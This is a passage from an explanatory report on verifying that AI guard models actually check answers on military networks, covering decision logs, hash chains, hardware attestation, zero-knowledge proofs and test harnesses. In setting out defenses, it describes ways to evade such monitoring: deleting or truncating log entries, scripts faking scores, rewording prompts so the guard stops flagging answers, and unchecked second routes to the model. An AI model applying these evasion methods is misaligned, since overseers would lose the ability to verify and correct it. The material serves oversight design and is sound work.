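But an evaluator at Anthropic would see no more of the military's use of Claude than METR does. For evaluators to examine the officer's guard model, the law would have to cover integrators and agencies that run safeguard pipelines, and give evaluators a right to enter classified networks.

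### What a reviewer can publish about classified evidence

METR's reviews suggest one approach, in which a reviewer says whether the secret evidence makes a safeguard look better or worse than the public evidence does, without revealing any of the secret evidence. METR also publishes statements about redactions, so readers know whether the published argument is missing a major part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions.

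This works because the companies agreed to it. On a classified network, the government decides what is secret, and a reviewer who disagrees and publishes anyway risks prosecution. The government could also classify the fact that it had removed a passage, for example if the passage would reveal the existence of a secret program.

Turner proposes that two or three members of his review body hold Top Secret clearances. They would inspect a classified system and give their colleagues an unclassified summary of whether it met the standard and why. If the others doubted the summary, they could vote to have another cleared person, possibly from outside the company, conduct a separate review. The annual report would state the number of cases in which secrecy kept the full body from making its own assessment.

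Turner argues that these summaries are the company's own work product, so the government has no authority to classify them. The government would probably dispute this, because under US rules a summary that reveals classified facts is itself classified, whoever writes it. Saying that the system meets the standard may reveal nothing, but saying that it fails because officers approve targets in four seconds might reveal how the military fights. The cleared members could therefore find it easier to explain a favorable finding than an unfavorable one. His draft would give the member an outside lawyer for such disputes.

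Numbers may be easier to release than reasons. A reviewer on the officer's network could run 200 known escalatory answers through the guard model and publish only that it caught 160. Readers could work out that the true detection rate for such answers was probably between 74% and 85%. If the guard model had caught 16 of 20, the rate would still be 80%, but the range would be about 58% to 92%. The report should therefore include the number of tests as well as the percentage.

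Before the test begins, the reviewer and the department should agree on what to publish. If officials decide after seeing the results, they can release a detection rate of 95% but classify a rate of 40%. If they have publicly promised to release the figure whatever it is, they can still withhold it, but outsiders will notice.

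## What logs must record to show that a check ran

A reviewer who runs 200 test answers through a guard model learns how well it works on the day of the test. To find out whether it also ran during the rest of the year, she needs records that the system made at the time. Many operators of military networks can truthfully say that they log everything users do, but those logs may not record what the guard model did.

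### Usage, security and decision logs

A usage log records who used the system, when and how much. Operators keep one for billing and reporting adoption. A security log records logins, failed attempts to open files and administrators' changes, so that investigators can trace a break-in or a leak. A decision log records the result of each check on an answer and what the wrapper did next.

Suppose someone had switched off the guard model on the morning of the staff officer's request. The usage log would show one request from her that afternoon, and the security log would show that she logged in properly and had permission to read the documents the wrapper retrieved. Both entries would look the same as if the guard model had run, but the decision log would have no verdict for her answer. If the operator logs changes to the guard model, the security log might also show an administrator turning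 it off, but it probably wouldn't show a crash.

Public statements about logging seldom make these distinctions. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) assured users of the department's chatbot that all interactions were "logged, and audited". It withheld details of the security architecture and didn't mention any check on the model's answers. Palantir's *AI ethics and governance* promises audit logs that capture "all system interactions", which could include guard-model verdicts, but the page doesn't mention verdicts or thresholds. An outsider could ask either operator for a blank log entry showing only the field names, which would reveal very little about any mission.

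### What one entry needs

The officer's answer scored 0.64 against a threshold of 0.7, so it went through. A useful entry for it would look something like this:

| Field | The officer's entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32:07 UTC | Whether the check ran before the answer went out |
| Request identifier | 48213 | Whether every answer has a verdict |
| Hash of the input | 9be2… | Which prompt and documents the model received |
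| Hash of the answer as checked | 51d7… | Which text the guard model read |
| Hash of the answer as delivered | 51d7… | Whether the officer received that same text |
| Model and guard versions | Model 4.1, guard 2.3 | Whether they match the operator's description |
| Threshold | 0.7 | Whether anyone has changed it |
| Score | 0.64 | How close the answer came to the threshold |
| Verdict | Pass | Whether it follows from the score and threshold |
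| Action | Delivered | Whether flagged answers reached users |
| Override, and by whom | None | Who let flagged answers through, and how often |

A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Recovering the text from its hash is impractical. If an investigator later obtains the officer's answer, she can compute its hash and compare it with the logged one to confirm that the guard model scored that exact text. The entry needs two hashes of the answer because the wrapper might rewrite it after the check.

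Every log entry should record the threshold, because an operator could otherwise raise it to 0.95 for one busy night and restore it before the auditor arrived. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents do, goes further by recording the exact version of the rules that applied to each action and the result of every test within them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes compliance guides that call for the system to write each record when the event happens, because a record reconstructed afterward is weaker evidence.

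The entry still doesn't record why the threshold is 0.7. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that approvals, waivers and the reasons for them belong in the same record as the technical events. They write that many organizations keep this information scattered across configuration files, email threads and other tools. On the officer's network, a separate entry should record who changed the threshold, who approved the change and why.

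### How a hash chain exposes a deletion

Anyone who controls a log may be able to edit it. An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones. Some use hardware such as write-once discs. Each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the entry before it, so the chain can expose edits but doesn't prevent them.

The three-entry chain below uses invented hashes shortened to four characters. A real hash made with the common SHA-256 formula has 64.

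| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request 101: score 0.12, delivered | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Request 102: score 0.91, flagged, delivered on a colonel's override | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | Request 103: score 0.30, delivered | b40a | 2f96 |

The system computes each entry's hash from its number, its content and the previous hash. Suppose an administrator deletes entry 2 to protect the colonel. An auditor's program then recomputes every hash from the top. Entry 1 is fine. The next entry is numbered 3, so one is missing, and its previous hash is b40a, although entry 1 has the hash 7c1e. The program reports a break. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log of this kind for AI agents, with a checker that distinguishes gaps in the numbering, wrong previous hashes, and entries whose content no longer matches their own hash.

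A more careful administrator would renumber entry 3 as entry 2, replace b40a with 7c1e and recompute the last hash, which might become e85d. The two remaining entries would then form a valid chain. To catch this, someone outside the administrator's control must have kept a copy of the old final hash, 2f96.

Removing only the newest entries is easier still, because the remaining entries form a valid chain without any recomputing. *PerceptFence* (2026), a design for filtering what an AI assistant sees on a shared screen, acknowledges that its chain checker accepts a log with its last entries removed, or even an empty log. Comparing the log with a saved copy of the final hash would reveal this too.

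An operator could send the log's latest hash to a second party every hour. On a classified network, officials would have to approve the transfer, but the hash is only 64 characters and reveals practically nothing about the entries. The inspector general could hold the hashes, or the department could publish them. Anyone who rewrote March's entries in June would have to make them match the hashes sent in March.

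*Mandato* uses a similar method, with regular timestamped checkpoints. It is designed to let an auditor verify that the log is complete without trusting the operator. But this can apply only to decisions that reached the log. If the wrapper sends an answer straight to the user without checking it, no entry is added and the chain stays intact.

A chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. A script could write "score 0.12, delivered" a million times without running the check, and the resulting chain would still be valid. Ruling this out requires hardware-signed evidence of which program ran.

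### Comparing two counts

To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record from a different part of the system. Suppose that over one month on the officer's network, the server that runs the model counts 1,000,000 calls. The guard model's log holds 962,000 verdicts. If each call produces one answer and each answer should have one verdict, then

1,000,000 − 962,000 = 38,000

outputs were either unchecked or unrecorded. The coverage was at least 96.2%, assuming that the verdicts are genuine and none is a duplicate. An operator that promised 95% has kept its promise. One that promised to check every answer has 38,000 cases to explain.

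The auditor should match request identifiers as well as compare totals. If the wrapper sent 12,000 answers to the guard model twice after a timeout, the 962,000 verdicts cover only 950,000 answers, and the real gap is 50,000. Self-critique can make the gap look too large if the auditor counts model calls, because the officer's single answer took two calls, one for the draft and one for the revision. In a pipeline like hers, the number of answers delivered is a better figure to start from.

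The pattern of missing verdicts can help explain why they are missing. Suppose 21,000 are missing from one weekend when the guard model was down and the wrapper let answers through unchecked. Another 9,000 are missing from urgent missions for which commanders had turned the check off. The remaining 8,000 are scattered across the month with no obvious cause.

Those 8,000 may be checks that ran but left no record. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* reports a test of its own log in which records were lost without warning when several programs wrote at once. The loss was 9.66% with two programs and 31.32% with eight. Those rates apply to one design, and a better-built log would lose far fewer records. But a 9.66% loss would leave only about 903,000 verdicts out of a million, so faulty logging alone could produce a gap much larger than 38,000. The auditor should rule out lost records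 before accusing anyone of skipping checks.

Two matching counts can also be incomplete, because both omit any requests that go to a second model server the auditor doesn't know about. She has to start with a map of every route from the users to a model, and a network engineer may be more useful for that than a log.

She also needs someone to keep the second count. The outside companies that host models for Palantir keep no prompts or answers, but a count of calls contains neither. Palantir's platform already tracks what customers spend on language models, so some record of the number of calls probably exists, although its purpose is to control costs.

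### What the rules require in late 2026

The public rules require a lot of logging, but none clearly requires a record of the verdicts of a guard model running on a military network.

US agencies take their basic logging rules from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). An audit record must establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. A verdict would fit this format. But each agency chooses which events to log, and NIST's examples are mostly security events such as password changes and failed logins. An agency could therefore comply by logging all of those events without logging any verdicts.

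The agency must explain why its chosen events are enough for investigating incidents. An auditor could use this requirement to ask how anyone would investigate a reckless answer without a record of whether the guard model had flagged it. The agency must also alert someone when logging fails, but it can decide whether to shut the system down or keep it running without records. Keeping a war-planning system running might be the right choice, as long as the auditor can find out when it ran without records.

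One of the catalog's add-on controls is closer to a decision log. When someone reviews information before its release, the system must keep the reviewer's credentials with the record of who handled the information. NIST also applies this to automated reviewers, so that "only approved review functions are used". An agency could treat a guard model as such a reviewer, but NIST doesn't mention guard models in this control. According to NIST, the August 2025 release of the catalog added and revised a few controls, but none in the section on audit records. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, from the federal program that approves cloud services, still used that release in 2026.

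The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) adapts the catalog for military and intelligence systems in CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022). The instruction applies to all national security systems and takes precedence wherever it differs from NIST's rules. It assumes that these systems face disloyal insiders and that skilled attackers may already be inside them, which is a good reason to keep logs out of reach of the people whose actions they record.

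CNSSI 1253 may soon change. On June 12, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) revoked the 1990 directive that gave the instruction its authority. The memorandum also re-established the committee and made NIST's standards the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The committee had 90 days to review all its existing instructions and another 90, ending around December 9, 2026, to rescind or harmonize those that needed it.

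*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs matched, and who verified the results. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data other high-risk systems must record.

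Article 12 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27 postponed it, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Cooley gives a date of August 2, 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

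Even then, the Act won't cover AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). A European army could run a copy of the officer's network without keeping the logs that Article 12 requires. The exclusion is harder to apply to a product that both soldiers and police use, because it covers only AI used "exclusively" for those purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* adds that national security is hard to distinguish from public security in practice.

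The 2025 memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. But the memorandum exempts AI that is part of a national security system, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* points out. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) also excludes those systems, and the intelligence agencies, from the inventory of AI uses that it asks agencies to compile.

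The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers national security systems, replaced a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change, notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the old memorandum came with a framework of concrete steps and prohibited uses. The new one requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and outcomes. The memorandum doesn't mention logs, though it is hard to see how anyone could do this for a guard model without a log of its decisions.

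NSPM-11 also ordered CNSS and OMB to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, and the memorandum doesn't require one. The policy could fill the gap in the logging rules without outsiders knowing.

### Secrecy, privacy and cost

Operators have good reason to be wary of detailed logs, because a spy who copied a log of full prompts and answers would have every question that a headquarters asked in a crisis. Storing hashes instead removes most of this danger, because the log can still show which text the guard model read without containing the text.

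Hashes of short or predictable texts need extra protection. A spy who suspected that an officer had sent one of 1,000 standard requests could hash all 1,000 and see whether any matched the logged hash. The system can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into each text before hashing it, and keeping those values outside the log. Times and volumes can also reveal information. A burst of planning requests at 3 a.m. might give away an operation, so the entries would have to stay classified, and only monthly totals and the occasional hash could leave the network.

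An auditor can't judge from hashes whether a verdict was right, so she needs some of the actual answers. The operator could keep the full text of 1% of them, which would be 10,000 answers in the month with a million calls. The auditor should control how the system picks the sample, or the operator might keep only harmless answers. Every other answer still needs its short entry so that the two counts can be compared.

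Storage is a weak reason not to keep a log of short entries. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds for each chained entry. If GenAI.mil's half a million near-daily users each received ten answers a day, a year of entries would take up less than a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Logging the full text of prompts, retrieved documents and answers would take much more space, about 250 gigabytes a day at 50 kilobytes per request.

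Users have an interest in privacy too. NIST warns that audit records can expose personal information, especially if they include what people typed or when they were active. Military users already have less privacy than the public. To use NIPRGPT, for example, they had to accept that the government could monitor and search their communications, except privileged ones such as those with lawyers and clergy. Even so, an officer might ask fewer frank questions if her commander could read them all. The log in *aiAuthZ* partly solves this problem by erasing the encrypted content after a set period but keeping the hashes and decisions, so an auditor can still verify the chain.

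Who keeps the log may matter more than what it contains. NIST cautions that privileged users may interfere with a system's audit records when they are being audited, and it recommends storing those records on a physically separate system. On the officer's network, the agency's inspector general could hold a copy of the decision log while the cloud host kept the count of calls. To hide unchecked answers, an operator would then have to alter records in two places it didn't control.

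A company could hold just the hashes and counts, since a second full copy of the logs would give spies another target. The Pentagon should also find this easier to accept than a safety stack run by the supplier. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval, and a company that stores only hashes and counts can do neither.

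## Cryptographic proof that a check ran

An operator could use a script to make up the scores in a decision log. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence that the operator can't easily fake. Some modern processors can provide it by signing an attestation, a statement that identifies the code that ran.

### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change a program running inside. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how the chip provides this protection. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip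 creates a separate key to encrypt the enclave's memory. To cheat, a cloud provider would need the manufacturer's help or a flaw in the chip.

Remote attestation uses the signing key to convince someone who can't inspect the machine. On the border-crisis officer's network, it might work like this:

1. The chip loads a program that contains the guard model and the rule for blocking answers. It computes a hash of the program, *m*.
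2. The program receives the officer's request, *x*, gets an answer from the language model and runs the guard model on it. An answer that passes becomes the response, *r*.
3. The program computes a hash of the request and response together, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).
4. The chip signs *m* and *d*.

A verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, compares *m* with the hash of the published code, and compares *d* with her own hash of the request and response.

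The verifier has to infer from the code that the guard model ran, because the signed statement doesn't record it. If the program computes *d* only after the guard model has passed an answer, and *m* matches that program, then the guard model must have passed this answer. A verifier who can't read the code learns only that some fixed program produced the response.

Compiling the same source code twice can give slightly different files with different hashes. Trask and colleagues recommend reproducible builds, in which everyone who compiles the source gets an identical file. The verifier should also supply a fresh random number for the chip to sign, so the operator can't reuse an old attestation.

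### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built such a system for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. They wanted to catch a developer who advertises a safety check but skips or alters it, through dishonesty or neglect. The developer won't let users inspect the whole agent because it contains trade secrets, such as the system prompt.

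One solution is to split the software in two. A public wrapper contains the guard and its settings, and handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The chip measures this wrapper first, and the developer then loads the private agent into it. Because the measurement covers the settings, a verifier who read them would notice if the threshold were set to 1, which would stop the guard from ever flagging anything.

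Jin and colleagues tested the design with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They used one guard for unsafe content and another that checks facts by searching the web. They then tampered with the system in three ways:

| What they changed | Attempts detected |
|---|---|
| A line of the guard's code | 10 of 10 |
| A random byte of the attestation | 100 of 100 |
| The response shown to the user | 100 of 100 |

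These perfect scores follow from the mathematics, because any such change produces a different hash or an invalid signature. The tests are a useful check for obvious software bugs, but they didn't include an attack on the chip or an attempt to fool the guard.

Running the guards and generating responses took 25% to 38% longer with an enclave. Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, which an officer who needs her options by evening wouldn't notice. Hosting cost 19.2 cents an hour on the larger machine that the enclave needed, compared with 1.04 cents on a small machine without one, a difference of only about $1,600 a year.

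However, neither machine ran a large language model, because the system sent every model call, including those to the content guard, Llama Guard 3, to an outside service. The attestation could prove that the wrapper had sent a request to the guard, but not which model had produced the verdict. Jin and colleagues leave verifiers to decide whether they trust such services. A closed network can't call outside services, so the guard model would have to run inside an enclave there, with its weights included in the measurement.

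The demonstration also left the request *x* out of *d*, so the proof tied the response to the guard but not to the request. If the officer asked whether an option was acceptable and the response was "Yes, go ahead", an investigator would need to know which option she meant. A dishonest operator could present the same response and proof with a more innocent request.

Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail ran does not prove that the agent is safe. The guardrail can make mistakes, and in their test the content guardrail missed nearly half of the unsafe examples. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it.

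An integrator could do the same thing without meaning harm. Suppose commanders complain about blocked answers, and the integrator rewrites the system prompt until the guard model stops blocking them. The model might now call the missile strike a "kinetic option", which the guard model doesn't classify as force, and every answer would still come with a valid proof.

For a particular answer, attestation can confirm that the check exists, which version ran, and what the program does with a flag. The auditor still has to count answers to find the coverage and test the guard model to find its detection rate.

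*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) applies attestation to an agent's actions. A monitor inside the enclave compares each action with an approved plan and records whether it allowed or blocked the action. The record is a hash chain, and one hardware signature covers all of it. The method added less than 1% to the running time on Intel processors and an NVIDIA H100, a GPU used to run large models. In earlier benchmarks cited in the paper, the overhead of the enclave itself was below 7%, so speed is probably not the main obstacle to attesting a guard model.

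*KNOX* also limits what the agent can request from the operating system, but the hardware's statement doesn't show that those limits were in place. An auditor should ask which settings take effect after the chip measures the program, since someone could change them without changing *m*.

### Secret tests of a secret model

Attestation can also help outsiders verify the detection rate. In Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues' *Attestable Audits* (2025), a model company sends its encrypted model into an enclave, and an auditor sends encrypted test questions and a scoring program. The enclave runs the test and publishes the score and hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's secrets. Users can later get an attestation that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

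An auditor could use this method to run 200 escalatory answers through the guard model on the officer's network without showing them to the operator. The operator couldn't tune the guard model to those answers, or submit a good guard model for testing and then quietly deploy a worse one.

The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors. It produced 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while a GPU without an enclave produced 202. Each token cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times excludes the enclave's overhead because it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor running without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected enclaves on GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times.

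Trask and colleagues have since tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a GPU enclave. They used private questions from MLCommons, an organization that develops AI benchmarks, and cite a computing overhead of less than 5%. But outsiders couldn't inspect some of Google's code because it was proprietary, and the testers relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation. AVERI, a research institute that ran the test with MLCommons, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. A Pentagon system would probably contain more secret code.

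### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a particular result without revealing its secret inputs. The operator first publishes a commitment to the guard model's weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. For each verdict, the operator generates a proof that those weights produced it. The verifier has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not a chip manufacturer.

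*NanoZK* (2026) keeps the model's weights and input private and makes the output public. With a guard model, the input would be the officer's classified answer, and the output would be the verdict. An outsider could in principle check the verdict without seeing the answer.

Generating the proofs takes a long time, though. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove an inference by Llama-2-7B, a small model by current standards. Checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *DiFR* (2025) reports that another system needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model of the same size. At that rate, proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

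A guard model's run is easier to prove than that of the model that writes the answer, because the guard can read a whole text at once and return a single score. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, reports the fastest relevant figures. One machine took 131 seconds to prove part of the computation for a 13-billion-parameter model reading 512 tokens. If each verdict took that long, a network producing a million answers a month would need about 50 such machines running nonstop, and more if the answers were longer. Proving the verdicts for a random sample of 59 answers would take one machine just over two hours.

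The operator could generate those proofs after the auditor chose the sample. They would show that the guard model gives the logged verdict on each text, which would expose a script that invents scores, but not that the model ran before the officer received her answer or that the wrapper would have blocked a flagged answer.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method, whose proofs take about 12 milliseconds to check. But the verifier sees some of the model's weights and intermediate values, which is a drawback if the guard model is secret.

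### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses attestation in a consumer service, Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it can send the request to this service. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it.

Apple records the hash of every release in a public append-only log and promises to publish the software within 90 days, or sooner if an update becomes available. A release may therefore be in use for weeks before researchers can inspect it. The servers have no remote login for administrators, and they delete a user's data after answering.

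These guarantees concern privacy and don't show whether anything checks the model's answers for harm. The officer's network could still use the method by having her terminal block any answer without a valid attestation from an approved guard program. If an operator skipped the check, the failure would be visible. Apple's servers have no general-purpose log and can release only log entries and metrics of types Apple has specified in advance. A guard model's score could be one of those types, so a system can keep strict secrecy and still produce a useful decision log.

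In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer, so in the meantime users depended partly on Apple's promises.

The four approaches prove different things and reveal different amounts:

| Approach | What it proves | What the verifier sees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-Guardrail | A particular wrapper handled this response | The wrapper's code and the response, but not the private agent | 25–38% more time; 18.5 times the hourly hosting price |
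| Attestable audit | A particular model earned this test score | The score and hashes, but not the weights or test questions | About 48 times the GPU price per token in the prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights produced this output | The output and proof, but not the weights and sometimes not the input | Minutes for one pass through a medium-sized model |
| Private Cloud Compute | The server runs publicly listed software | The software, but not users' data | Specially secured servers and public releases of all the software |

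### If the guard's code is secret

Proof-of-Guardrail depends on public code, and an operator of a classified system may refuse to publish its code. The operator could use an open-source guard model, but the written definition of escalation might be classified, and an adversary could search the code for weaknesses.

Alternatively, someone with a clearance could read the code on the public's behalf. *RFC 9334*, from the internet standards body IETF, describes the roles involved. A verifier holds the expected values for a system, compares the system's evidence with them, and issues a result that others can rely on. On the officer's network, the inspector general's staff could read the guard program, compile it themselves, and record its hash, which they could publish without the code.

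Outsiders would then have to trust the inspector general's reading of the code, but they would no longer need to trust the operator to keep running that same code. Human reading seems hard to avoid for now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that enclaves can't yet verify workloads in detail unless someone directly observes the customer's code or data.

Trask and colleagues describe a way to reduce the amount of secret code people have to read. The owner publishes most of the program and hides the sensitive parts. Software then confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out. This could show that a secret guard model doesn't leak plans, but it couldn't show that the model recognizes escalation.

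Every update changes *m*, even one that only fixes a spelling mistake. If the guard program changes as often as the department adopts new models, the inspector general's staff might have to review it every month. Keeping the guard in a small program, separate from the main model, would make these reviews easier.

### Who holds the hardware's root key

An attestation is only as trustworthy as whoever vouches for the chip's key. In Jin and Schnabl's prototypes, AWS vouched for the key and also owned the machines. If AWS ran a safeguard pipeline on one of the War Department's classified networks, its attestations would amount to AWS vouching for itself. An attestation from an Intel enclave in another company's cloud would be better evidence, because the cloud company couldn't forge Intel's signature.

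Apple goes further in Google's data centers. For components that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestations that trace back to at least two independent vendors.

The Pentagon might prefer to certify its own machines. The IETF document allows for owners who certify only their own devices, partly because physical possession of a device makes various attacks possible. This would protect the department against a tampered server from a supplier, but it would give outsiders less assurance, because the department could certify a key that wasn't inside a genuine enclave.

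Physical access is a problem even if the manufacturer is honest. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that researchers with physical access defeated the latest enclave protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. *KNOX* excludes physical attacks from its guarantees. Guards at a classified site keep foreign spies away from the servers, but the operator's technicians can still open the servers.

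Apple's original system has some defenses against this. Apple photographs the components in high resolution before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the inspection when the servers reach the data center. A cleared auditor could monitor that inspection for servers on the officer's network.

### Getting the proof off an air-gapped network

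A verifier on the officer's network can check an attestation without an internet connection if she has the manufacturer's certificates. Letting outsiders check it is harder, because even a file of hashes would reveal when the headquarters was busy.

The IETF document describes a "passport model" that suits this problem. A traveler shows a birth certificate to the passport office, and the border guard later sees only the passport. Similarly, a verifier inside the officer's network could check a million attestations and release a single monthly statement: "962,000 of 1,000,000 answers had a valid attestation from guard program 7f3a…". Officials could review the statement before someone carried it out on a disc.

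Outsiders would have to trust whoever did the counting, but the document also allows a verifier to give evidence about itself. The counting program could run in its own enclave and sign its count. Unlike the guard program, it would contain no military secrets, so the department could publish its code. An outsider could then confirm which program had counted the attestations without seeing any of them. The number of delivered answers, 1,000,000, would still have to come from a separate record.

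The monthly statement also needs protection against reuse. An outside group could publish a random number at the end of each month, and a courier could carry it into the network. The chip would sign the number and the total together, so the operator couldn't have prepared the statement before that date.

If officials won't release even a total, a verifier's representative could inspect the records on site. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a controlled room where the representative can take away only what they remember, while the other side watches for attempts to extract more than the inspection requires. The public would then have to rely on the representative's word, with no signature to check.

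### Ruling out a second route to the model

An attestation from one enclave is not evidence about the server next to it. The officer's chatbot could produce a valid proof for every answer while another copy of the same model sent unchecked target lists to a planning program. Making her terminal reject answers without proofs wouldn't help, because those lists never reach it.

One solution is to make other copies useless by delivering the weights encrypted and having a key server release the decryption key only to an enclave running the approved guard program. The necessary parts exist. In the attestable-audit design, the company verifies an enclave and then encrypts its model for it. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs release the keys for their encrypted connections only after attestation succeeds, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

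This works only if nobody on the network has an unencrypted copy. Someone also has to control the key. If the model company controlled it, the company could disable the system by refusing to release the key, and the White House's June memorandum tells agencies to prevent that. If the department controlled it, the department could give the key to a program without the safeguards. The inspector general could keep a record of every release so that the department couldn't do this unnoticed.

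Another approach is to monitor the cables into and out of a data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed to verify international agreements on AI. The device hashes all the data that enters or leaves the data center. An inspector can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to give the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

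On the officer's network, the device would sit between the model servers and everything else, and the operator would have to produce an attestation for each answer in the sample. If a share *p* of the answers had no valid attestation, the chance of finding at least one of them in *k* random picks would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the auditor picked 3,200 answers to check, it would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that let just one answer in 1,000 bypass the guard model. But the operator would have to store all the traffic in case the auditor asked for it, which is a heavy demand on a secure system that normally erases each session.

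Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The design assumes that someone physically monitors the building, and it isn't meant to detect secret communication devices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that network taps also require limits on side channels, which are ways to move data without using the monitored connections.

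Those gaps matter most if the operator is trying to deceive the auditor. An integrator that forgot to connect an old test server to the guard model would have no reason to hide the server, and a cleared auditor with a network map and access to the server room could probably find it without cryptography.

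## Test harnesses and the measurement of escalation

An auditor can use a test harness to measure whether the guard model recognizes dangerous answers, which attestation would not show even if it were valid for every answer. A test harness is software that repeatedly runs fixed scenarios through a system and scores the results. On the border-crisis officer's network, a harness might submit the armored-brigade crisis 300 times, save every reply, and count how many recommended force without a warning.

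An audit examines evidence of what a system did in service, such as logs, code and settings, and may include a harness test. Live monitoring tracks real requests as they arrive, so it covers the situations officers face. But each request comes only once, and nobody can see what the officer would have received with the guard model switched off. A harness can repeat the same request with the guard model on and off, but its requests are artificial.

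DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI's 'unpredictable behaviors' and safeguard autonomous systems* reports an Army deal worth about $6.3 million for a related tool called GUARD, which is supposed to analyze AI behavior "before, during, and after field tests". The award notice concerns autonomous systems, so the software may never run on a chatbot like the officer's.

### Why escalation is hard to score

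A harness for arithmetic can compare each reply with the right answer, but crisis advice often has no agreed right answer. Moving an allied battalion forward might deter the hostile brigade if it is bluffing, but might start the war if the brigade's commander fears an attack. Sometimes a firm response is correct. A system that recommended a diplomatic protest in every crisis would be useless to an ally under attack, yet it would get an excellent score on any scale that only counts force.

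In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe a treaty that banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behavior before it happens.

Researchers therefore tend to measure how forceful a model's choices are and leave aside whether they are wise. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, designed a wargame with eight simulated nations, all run by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, which earned these points:

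| Kind of action | Points |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
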